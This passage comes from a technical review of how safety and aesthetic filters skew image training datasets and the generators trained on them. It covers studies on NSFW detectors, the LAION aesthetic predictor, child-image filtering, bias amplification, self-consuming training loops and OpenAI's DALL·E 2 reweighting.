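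For each identity word, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and the high-scoring subset. PMI here is the logarithm of r / R, the ratio from the share formula. It is positive if captions with the word reached the subset more often than average, and negative if less often. "Latino" and its variants had a PMI of −0.95, so captions with these words reached the subset at about 40% or 50% of the average rate, depending on whether the logarithm is natural or base 2.

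"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians also appeared in the high-scoring subset more often than chance would predict, while words for men, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. The subset had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

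Captions don't reliably indicate race, because people rarely mention that someone in a picture is white. "White" had the same pointwise mutual information (PMI) as the Latino words, but it appeared in 9,617 captions in the subset, while they appeared in 26. Many of those 9,617 captions probably use "white" to describe objects or clothes, as many did in CommonPool.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, so the table uses the lower threshold of 6:

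| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

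The predictor seems to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, which would explain much of the difference between cultures that Taylor and colleagues interpret as a preference for Western and Japanese art. European sculpture and decorative art scored no higher than art from Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department. Of the 177 highest-scoring images, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, including 32 by Hokusai and 23 by Hiroshige. Whichever explanation is right, a curator who used this threshold would lose nearly all the museum's African and Islamic art.

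A test on paintings alone largely avoids this problem. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, mostly by Western artists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. For paintings, the score largely measures realism. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, 208 reached 6.5, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

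Taylor and colleagues connect the results for women to the "male gaze", the Western artistic tradition of depicting women for male viewers' pleasure. The caption counts are consistent with this, but they don't show how the images depict women. The scores for nude paintings are harder to reconcile with the theory, since only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nudes scored 6.5 or higher.

### Whose ratings trained it

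Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's scoring patterns to three sets of ratings. They could find one set only through an unlisted video that LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had shared on a chat server.

| Source | Images | Who rated them | Typical ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
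| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 volunteers | 1 |

The second set has about 176,000 ratings, an average of 1.2 per image, and the 50 most active participants supplied 87.4% of them. Black and colleagues gave the same total for the predictor's whole training data, so they may have been describing only this set or an earlier version of the predictor. According to the dataset's documentation, the raters were mostly Western and tended to prefer fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

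The ratings in the three sets also measure different things. Contest members judged how good a photograph was for a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The other raters judged each picture on its own. Schuhmann explained in the video that he chose the mix of the three sets according to his own taste. About 60% of the images were contest photographs, which could explain the preference for realism, but nobody has tested this by retraining the predictor without them.

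### Equal counts, different pictures

Replacing rejected images, as Hoak and McDaniel did until every texture prompt had five that passed, equalizes the number of images per prompt but doesn't correct the skew within each prompt. Suppose that 40% of the images a generator makes for a texture are smooth and 60% are rough, and that an NSFW filter passes 30% of the smooth ones and 90% of the rough ones. Out of 100 images, 12 smooth and 54 rough ones pass, so the smooth share falls from 40% to about 18%. If the curator keeps generating images until 100 pass, which takes about 152 images, the smooth share is still about 18%.

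The highest flag rate that Hoak and McDaniel saw was 60%. At that rate, getting five images through the filter would take 12 or 13 attempts per prompt. Recording the attempts would at least show which prompts the filter had affected most.

Filters unrelated to NSFW content can have the same effect. To measure gender bias in Stable Diffusion, Girrbach and colleagues generated pictures for thousands of words describing people, and kept only those that showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender. For each word, they stopped once they had kept 100 pictures or generated 500. The generator may rarely draw just one person for a word like "teammate", and the 100 pictures kept would then be poor evidence of what it normally draws.

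Text-match filters can make a class more uniform. *Diffusion Curriculum* (2024) generated extra training images for iWildCam, a collection of often poor-quality animal photographs from automatic cameras. Raising the CLIPScore threshold left images that showed the animals' typical features more clearly but looked less like the original photographs. The threshold made little difference for images based on ImageNet classes, because nearly all had similar scores.

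Counts of women and men also don't show which women a filter removes. *Large image datasets* (2020) averaged the NSFW scores of the images in each ImageNet class and found that the highest-scoring classes mostly showed young women. The bikini class averaged 0.859 for the combined probability of hentai, porn and "sexy". A filter based on that sum would remove most of the class, and the women left in the dataset would be older and more fully dressed on average. Some removals would be justified, since the audit confirmed 24 voyeuristic beach photographs in the class.

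### Filters that lean in opposite directions

LAION's NSFW detector removes too many pictures of women, while its aesthetic predictor gives high scores to many pictures whose captions mention women. Using both could leave the ratio of women to men unchanged but still change the kinds of pictures women appear in. The invented example below starts with 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men. The NSFW filter keeps half the pictures of women playing sports, 80% of their posed portraits, 90% of the pictures of them at work and every picture of a man. The aesthetic filter then keeps half the posed portraits and a fifth of the other pictures, regardless of gender.

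| | Women: before → after | Men: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Playing sports | 200 → 20 | 200 → 40 |
| Posed portraits | 300 → 120 | 100 → 50 |
| At work | 500 → 90 | 700 → 140 |
| Total | 1,000 → 230 | 1,000 → 230 |

Posed portraits have gone from 30% of the pictures of women to 52%, and there are now twice as many sportsmen as sportswomen. Counting only gender would not reveal these changes, because the dataset is still exactly half women.

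No published study seems to have tested whether this happens, so it remains an inference from separate audits of the two filters. The *HiDream-O1-Image* pipeline uses both kinds of filter, but it uses LAION's original aesthetic predictor, while Taylor and colleagues audited the improved one. The audits also identified women differently, one from labels of the people in the pictures and the other from captions. The preference for pictures of women appeared at a threshold of 6.5, so it may be weaker at a lower one.

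A curator could test for it by running both filters on a labelled collection and comparing what women and men are doing in the pictures before and after. Girrbach and colleagues made a similar comparison within LAION-400M by taking all captions with any of 63 crime-related words and checking who appeared in the pictures. The share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high. They had only the finished dataset, which LAION had already filtered with CLIP, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the web and how much from the filter.

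Some dataset releases allow a partial test of a filter's effect. Aubin and colleagues published a Private Detector NSFW score for every image in MONET, so anyone can calculate which groups a stricter threshold would remove, but not which groups the original threshold removed.

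## What filtered data does to the models trained on it

A skewed dataset does harm mainly through the models trained on it. To measure a filter's effect on a model, researchers have to train the same model on data with and without the images the filter removes. Comparing generators from different companies doesn't work, because they also differ in design, size and the rest of their training data. Few teams can pay for the extra training runs, but Friedrich and colleagues carried out 21 such runs for *No Safe Dose*.

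### Seven datasets for one generator

The training images came from three public collections of pictures made with the generators FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard classified about 96,000 of the 7.94 million images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers made seven datasets by removing the unsafe images, repeating them or drawing smaller samples. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on each dataset for 100,000 steps with identical settings.

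Each model then generated 10,000 images. A thousand of the prompts were harmless, and the other 9,000 tried to elicit unsafe pictures in LlavaGuard's nine categories. LlavaGuard also judged the results:

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% |
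| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% |

Only the training data changed, so the experiment shows that unsafe training images caused some of the unsafe outputs. The effect appeared only with prompts written to elicit such content. For harmless prompts, the rate stayed near 1% regardless of the dataset, and the team attributes most of that to detector error.

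The training data clearly affected how often the models generated nudity. LlavaGuard flagged nudity in 2.7% of images from the model trained on 0% unsafe images, 4.5% from the model trained on the original data and 5.1% from the model trained on 5% unsafe images. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. One explanation is that a model has to be trained on nudity to generate it well, whereas a hateful picture may combine ordinary objects and people.

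Results also vary by chance between training runs. The team repeated the 0% and 1.2% runs with four more random seeds each. The average share of unsafe outputs ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% across the five 0% models and from 21.6% to 22.0% across the five 1.2% models, so the ranges don't overlap. In the published table, the first row and the first column contain the same numbers, probably by mistake, but the ranges still don't overlap without either. The other five datasets had only one run each, so the small difference between the 5% and 9.6% models could be noise.

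### Proportion or exposure

The model trained on the million-image dataset with 9.6% unsafe images produced unsafe images 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model trained on the original dataset, although both datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the proportion of unsafe images matters, not their number. If so, removing a given share of the unsafe images should help as much in a dataset of a billion images as in one of a million.

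However, the design doesn't fully separate proportion from exposure, because when training length is fixed, a higher proportion always means more exposure. Every model processed 256 images in each of 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million in total, counting repeats. The model trained on the original dataset therefore processed each unsafe picture about three times, for about 310,000 exposures in total. The model trained on the smaller dataset processed each one about 26 times, for about 2.5 million. The experiment didn't test the effect of keeping the proportion the same and training for ten times as long.

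The number of different unsafe pictures seems to matter less. When 1.2% of the images were unsafe, cutting the dataset from 7.94 million images to 1 million left 12,000 unsafe pictures but made no significant difference to the outputs. The 100,000-image dataset did worse than the larger ones, which the team attributes to its lack of variety.

The full-size datasets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images contained only the original 96,000 unsafe pictures, repeated about four and nine times, which may help explain why the rate of unsafe outputs barely rose between them. A dataset with 829,000 different unsafe pictures might have had a stronger effect. The team fitted a curve that levels off at about 27% unsafe outputs. It matches the seven results well, but a good fit was almost guaranteed because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the experiment tested only four proportions.

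### What "0%" leaves in

The model trained on "0%" data still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this largely to the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. The encoder had learned from its own web data, and they left it unchanged during training. To test this explanation, they retrained the generator with CLIP's text encoder and with that of SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings.

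| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs after training on 0% | After training on 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the original choice) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The choice of encoder affects the floor. A generator three times as large, with the original encoder, had almost the same floor, 16.3%.

But "0%" means only that LlavaGuard found no unsafe images. The team also ran Llama Guard, ShieldGemma 2 and the Stable Diffusion checker on a subset of the training images, and their results matched LlavaGuard's on only 62% to 70% of the images. These figures don't show how many unsafe images LlavaGuard missed, because each detector uses a different standard for what is unsafe. But if it missed as many as it found, the "0%" dataset was about 1.2% unsafe. In this experiment, going from 0% to 1.2% raised unsafe outputs by four percentage points, so that many missed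 images could account for a few points of the floor.

The encoder test doesn't rule this out. To produce an unsafe picture on request, a generator needs an encoder that represents the request and training that taught it to draw the content. SafeCLIP could lower the floor by weakening the encoder's representation of the request, even if the generator learned to draw the content from pictures that LlavaGuard missed. But LlavaGuard also judged the outputs, where it would probably miss the same kinds of image. Missed training images could therefore raise the measured floor only if LlavaGuard recognised their content more often in the outputs than in the training data.

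Some of the floor may be false alarms. The floor was 9.2% when measured with either Llama Guard or the Stable Diffusion checker, and 19.3% with ShieldGemma 2. The generator could also have combined harmless things it had learned separately, such as a knife and a frightened face. Training on a dataset filtered by all four detectors would help to separate these causes, but the team didn't do this. The experiment shows that the encoder influences the floor, but not how much of it comes from the encoder alone.

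Later training can also undo much of a filter's benefit. The team trained all seven models further on about 3,100 attractive images that none of the four detectors had flagged as unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs rose for every model. It went from 16.6% to 25.3% for the 0% model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the 1.2% model, so the gap between them shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The team suspects the models became better at drawing in general, including unsafe content. A curator who filters a large dataset for NSFW content and then finishes training on a small aesthetic one may therefore keep only part of the safety gain.

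### Losses that averages hide

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering and call filtering "effectively free". They had each model generate 30,000 images from MSCOCO captions and compared these with real photographs using FID, which measures how much the overall statistics of two image collections differ (lower is better). They also calculated CLIPScore and ImageReward.

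| Unsafe training images | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

This filter removed only 1.2% of the images, whereas the strict setting in DataComp flagged 14.4%. Averages can also hide a serious loss in a small group. If pictures of older women made up 1% of the test and their CLIPScore fell from 0.26 to 0.20, the overall average would fall by 0.0006. That drop is smaller than the differences between the models in the table, so it would be easy to miss.

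In the experiment, the model trained on only 100,000 images had an FID of 26.5, better than any of the four full-size models. But when the team used a different image-recognition network to compare that model's pictures for the 10,000 safety prompts with real ones, the distance was about twice as large as for the other models. The team interprets this as a loss of variety that the main quality test did not detect.

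*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether removing every image of a child from the training data makes a model worse at particular subjects. Child-safety organisations recommend this filtering for datasets that also contain adult sexual content, because a model trained on both might combine them.

They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. The most sensitive one combined a vision-language model with a list of 556 words, and flagged an image if either indicated a child. On about 10,000 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions, it caught 93.9% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the others. The best method that used only the image caught 87.9% and wrongly flagged 10.9%, so the combined method's extra 6 percentage points of recall came with more than three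 times as many false alarms. The word list caused many false alarms because it also matched parts of words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

The filter removed 27.2% of the images in the full Conceptual Captions dataset. About 7% of the dataset's images show children, so roughly three quarters of the removed images showed no children. At least 9,800 images of children probably remained.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two collections, Conceptual Captions and LAION-Face, a set of 34 million web images containing faces. They kept the data order and initial weights the same. Each model generated 50 pictures for each of the prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman", and at least three people rated every picture.

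| Prompt | Effect of filtering Conceptual Captions | Effect of filtering LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| "playground" | No clear change | Raters 2.3 points less confident, on a seven-point scale, that it showed a playground |
| "mother" | Women looked 12.5 years older | Women looked 8.8 years older, and more pictures looked like paintings or dolls |
| "woman" | No clear change | No clear change in age, but more pictures looked like paintings or dolls |

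The study's introduction mentions a loss of young women for both "woman" and "mother", but the ratings support this only for "mother". *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from Creţu's research centre, adds that babies disappeared from the "mother" pictures. The filter probably removed mothers with young children and kept those with grown-up children, which would explain the loss of young women, but the team didn't test this.

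Filtering made the model worse at playgrounds only when it was trained on LAION-Face, probably because every image in that collection contains a face. The faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter would have removed most of those pictures. More than half of the pictures in Conceptual Captions show no people, which would have left enough pictures of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

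CMMD, an average quality measure that, like FID, compares generated images with real ones, did not reflect the loss of playgrounds. It showed no significant change for the LAION-Face model on any of four test sets. It is therefore hard to accept similar averages as proof that the filter in *No Safe Dose* did not worsen the model's output for any subject or group.

Reducing false positives did not reliably help. On LAION-Face, a more precise detector cut the false positive rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, and the mothers no longer looked significantly older. On Conceptual Captions, a more precise detector still left mothers looking 13.6 years older, and it made playgrounds harder to draw. Some of the damage therefore probably comes from correct removals, which a better detector would not prevent. Each filtered model was trained only once, though, so chance may explain some of the differences between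 the two filters.

Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to solve only part of the problem. It would still contain many images of playgrounds after filtering, so a model could learn to draw them. But if the filter removes young mothers more often than older ones, the remaining mothers will be too old on average, however large the dataset is.

### Comparing a model with its training data

Developers who can't afford a second training run sometimes compare a model's output directly with its training data. This can make a model seem to amplify a bias that it only reproduces.

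Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LAION for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they took 500 training images whose captions named it. They also generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then used CLIP to estimate the percentage of women among the training images, T, and among the generated ones, G, and defined amplification as

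A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

If women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, the training images would be 25 percentage points from an even split and the generated ones 40, so A would be 15 points. A averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts, which suggests that the model made existing imbalances much worse.

But more than half of the captions mentioned gender, while none of the prompts did. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of them showing women, removing the pictures whose captions mention gender at these rates would leave about 6 women and 56 men, so women's share would fall from 20% to about 10%. A model that drew 10% women for the prompt "mechanic" would seem to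 have halved their share, even though it matched the pictures whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
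| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The original captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 |

The remaining 4.35 points could be real amplification or further differences in wording, which can have a large effect. Women appeared in 9% of the images for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and in 65% of those for "A photo of an attorney at work". The model's text encoder may also contribute, but its training data is private. The generated images nearly matched the training data when the prompts were the captions themselves. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model wasn't simply reproducing pictures it had memorised.

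The same problem affects a claim in *No Safe Dose*, where Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification. But nine in ten of their prompts were designed to elicit unsafe images, and presumably few training captions resembled those prompts. With harmless prompts, 0.9% of the outputs were unsafe, slightly below the 1.2% in the training data.

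Curators can use this result to make a rough forecast. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, LAION's NSFW detector would have cut women's share of the Conceptual Captions sample from 36% to 32%. If a generator matches its data as closely as Stable Diffusion did, it should draw women about four percentage points less often for prompts worded like the captions. For a plain prompt such as "mechanic", the filter's pass rates on captions that don't mention gender are a better basis for the forecast, since those captions resemble the prompt most.

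That forecast is an inference from separate studies. No published experiment seems to have compared the people in images from matched generators trained on data with and without filtering by LAION's detector, a CLIP filter or an aesthetic filter. OpenAI's comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions of its generator GLIDE comes closest.

### From human choices to generated videos

The evidence is more direct for preference scores, because developers often train generators to raise them. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces gender bias from the human choices used to train the scores, to the scores, and then to video generators tuned with them.

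The first comparison used pairs of images in which one showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In the HPSv2 data, people tended to prefer the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data, they tended to prefer the woman for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence on their own. If each activity were equally likely to favor the man or the woman, a split at least as uneven as 18 of 26 would happen about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 of 18 almost half the time.

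The team then generated matched pictures of men and women doing 42 activities and scored them against prompts that didn't mention gender. They also tuned a video generator to raise each score and counted the men and women in its videos for similar prompts. In the table, a positive gap means men scored higher.

| Score used for tuning | Gap between men and women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos afterwards |
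|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

The direction is the same at each stage for HPSv2.0 and PickScore. The training data for HPSv2.1 is unpublished, so nobody can check its first stage. The sizes are harder to explain. Plain CLIP had a gap of −0.07, close to PickScore's −0.12, but tuning with PickScore cut the share of men by about 21 percentage points. Tuning may magnify a small preference by repeatedly pushing the generator in the same direction. The scores could also reward some other feature that tends to appear with women in the videos.

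In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues trained two new scores on the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. They always labelled the man's picture as better for the first score and the woman's for the second. Men made up 98% of the people in the videos after tuning with the first score and 65% after tuning with the second. Only the labels differed, so the experiment is causal evidence that preferences in the training data can change whom a generator draws. Men remained the majority even with the second score because the original generator produced so many more men than women.

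Real preference data is never this one-sided, and tuning a model with a score affects it more than filtering its data once with the same score. The ethnicity results are hard to use at all because some published values are as low as −0.43, although values cannot fall below −0.14 under the team's own definition.

### Generating, filtering and training again

Repeated filtering can come closer to the effect of tuning. A developer generates images, keeps the ones with the best scores, trains a new model on them and repeats the process. This can also happen without anyone planning it. Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones that users chose to enlarge, so a model trained on it learns from another model's filtered output.

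Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process leads. In their version, the model generates K images and a user keeps one of them. The probability of keeping image k is

P(keep xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ)),

where r(x) is the score of image x. For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model learns only from the kept images. When K is very large, the share p(x) of each kind of image changes to

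new p(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / M,

where M is the average of exp(r) over all the images the current model generates. Kinds of image with above-average values become more common in every round, and the others become rarer.

Suppose a model draws two kinds of portrait equally often, and one kind scores 0.5 points higher. This is about the gap that PickScore gave the two example portraits. The formulas give the higher-scoring kind these shares:

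| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Keeping one of two images | Keeping one of very many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 82% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) keeps rising until all the images have the same score. The size of each increase depends on how much the scores still vary. In the end, only the highest-scoring kinds of image remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model's output. The proof assumes that every new model learns its training data perfectly, that the scores have an upper limit, and that some of the original model's images reach that limit.

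The researchers tested the process on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They first scored each picture by a classifier's confidence that it showed a plane, and after ten rounds the generator produced almost only planes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also found that the share of planes grew each round under the assumption that people prefer them.

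The second score, the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, is more relevant to dataset curation because it wasn't designed to favour any class. The class shares still diverged because the classifier tended to be more confident about some classes than others. A preference score that rates characters above designs, as HPSv3 did for FLUX's images, could similarly skew a generated dataset even if the curator had no preference for either subject.

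Adding real images in every round limits the drift. In a test where real images made up two thirds of the training data, the class shares stayed roughly even while the average score rose and then levelled off. The mathematics shows why. Keeping one image in K can multiply the share of any kind of image by at most K. If kept images make up a fraction s of the training data, and s is less than 1/K, no kind of image can ever exceed

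(1 − s) / (1 − sK)

times its share among the real images. With one image kept out of four and s = 20%, the limit is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The guarantee is loose, since a subject that makes up 10% of the real images could still grow to 40%. It also protects only the balance of the real images, so if an earlier filter had already removed many of the older women from them, adding them back in every round would preserve that skew.

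People's preferences may change as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assumed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that users gradually come to like what the model shows them. Without real data, any distinct kind of image can then take over if it starts with a large enough lead, because users' tastes shift towards it as it becomes more common. With enough real data, the process ends in the same mixture wherever it starts.

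Stability may require keeping filtered output to a very small share of the training data. If users choose an image 73% of the time when it scores one point higher than another, the team's published bounds guarantee a single outcome only when that share is below 1%. The bounds are cautious, so processes with much more filtered output may also be stable. Both studies' image experiments used small generators and simple data, so how quickly a large text-to-image model would lose variety is still a prediction.

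## Correcting and documenting a filtered dataset

In 2022, OpenAI found that its filters had skewed the training data for the image generator DALL·E 2, and it corrected much of the skew without putting any discarded images back. This is still one of the few cases in which a developer measured the skew, traced it to the filter and tested a correction.

### The DALL·E 2 filters

OpenAI trained classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It defined each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained the classifiers on them. It then improved the classifiers by having people label more images, chosen in two ways. To reduce false positives, it set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every unsafe image and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To reduce false negatives,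 it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which unsafe images they tended to miss, and had people label the images in the full collection that looked most like the missed ones.

For the final filtering, OpenAI chose thresholds that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's content policy.

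To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men, while the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women.

The filters used only the images, but counting words in the captions gave a quick measure of their effect. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, their balance would have moved from 50:50 to about 48:52. That shift is too small to explain why a model would draw almost only men for "a ceo". The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures of female executives than of pictures of women overall. The captions of those pictures may not have mentioned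 gender, in which case counting "woman" would miss the loss. OpenAI did not publish how many images it generated for the prompt, so chance could also have contributed.

### Weighting the surviving images

OpenAI explains its correction with an example. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, and a filter removes half the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures. That leaves 250 cat pictures and 125 dog pictures, so a generator trained on them would produce cats twice as often as dogs. Counting each dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

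Real datasets rarely come with a label for every group that a filter might affect. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a surviving image is

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

In the example, dogs make up 50% of the unfiltered sample and 33% of the filtered one, so 60% of the dogs in the combined sample come from the unfiltered data. Each dog that passed the filter gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. By the same calculation, each cat gets 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat. An image with a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 4, because images like it are four times as common there as in the filtered data.

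Weighting examples by group reverses the effect of the pass rates. Filtering multiplies a group's share of the dataset by r / R, where r is the group's pass rate and R is the overall pass rate, so the ideal weight is R / r. For dogs, the weight is 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5.

The classifier must not be too accurate. All the surviving images passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. If the filter had removed 5% of the data, that weight would be about 0.95. OpenAI used a simple linear model on vectors from a small version of CLIP. The model could detect broad categories that the filters had made less common, but it could not predict the decision on a single image.

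After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the bias. OpenAI also recounted the caption words, weighting each one by its image's weight. The reductions for "man" and "woman" were now 1% and −1%. OpenAI swapped the two words' earlier figures in the published sentence, so it isn't clear which word ended up slightly more frequent than before. Either way, the gap between them shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

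The correction was meant only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, so even a perfect correction would have left a model that drew more men than women for "a ceo".

### What weights cannot restore

Weighting the remaining images cannot make up for a kind of image that a filter has removed entirely. When Creţu and colleagues filtered out pictures of children, babies disappeared from the generated pictures of mothers, and weighting could not have brought them back. Weighting could have made up for some of the missing young mothers, but only if enough pictures of them had survived the filter.

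When only a few images survive, large weights make the model learn from the same pictures again and again. Suppose a pool has 500 photographs and 500 paintings, and a filter keeps 490 of the photographs but only 10 of the paintings. Each photograph gets a weight of 0.51 and each painting a weight of 25. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted images such a set is worth with the formula

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw².

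Here the formula gives 500² / 6,378, or about 39. The weighted dataset has the right balance, but for some purposes it contains no more information than 39 images. In the milder cats-and-dogs case, the 375 surviving images are equivalent to 333 by the same formula.

Repetition can also make a generator copy its training data. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 training prompts with an early model and found a few hundred that duplicated training images, all of which had near-duplicates in the dataset. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, and a model trained on the rest produced no copies in the same test. Giving an image a weight of 25 has roughly the same effect as including 25 copies of it, so extreme weights could cause copying again. Curators can cap the weights to limit this risk, but some of the skew then remains.

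### Later tests of reweighting

OpenAI adapted its method from work by Choi and colleagues on an older type of image generator. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) tested it on diffusion models, a type that learns to turn noise into images and includes Stable Diffusion. They combined a large skewed dataset with a small balanced one, trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and used its output to weight the images from the skewed dataset.

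On three image collections, this plain reweighting gave a worse FID than using no weights in 9 of 12 tests. In a test with faces, 80% of them women's, more than three quarters of the skewed images received weights below 0.01, so the model learned almost nothing from them. The classifier had become overconfident about individual images, a problem OpenAI had tried to prevent by using a weak classifier. OpenAI's task was also easier because it could compare the filtered data with the entire unfiltered dataset. A curator who has kept only a small sample of the rejected images is in a situation closer to the one Kim and colleagues studied.

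Kim and colleagues' improved method uses the noise that diffusion models add to images in training. Noise hides the details that distinguish individual pictures, which makes the classifier's estimates less extreme and more accurate. They calculated a separate weight for each noise level and added a correction that steers the model away from the skewed data and towards the balanced data. The method had the best FID in all 12 tests, and most of the improvement came from the correction. With the smallest balanced set for CIFAR-10, FID was 12.99 without either change, 13.27 with the new weights alone, 11.62 with the correction alone and 11.51 with both.

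Plain reweighting did help on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The goal was for each of four groups to make up 25% of the generated faces, and a classifier estimated the shares:

| | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA itself | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| Generated, no weights | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
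| Generated, plain reweighting | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| Generated, improved method | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% |

Neither method reached 25% for every group. A model trained only on the balanced images didn't either, with shares from 19.3% to 29.8%. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the model or from the classifier that counted the faces.

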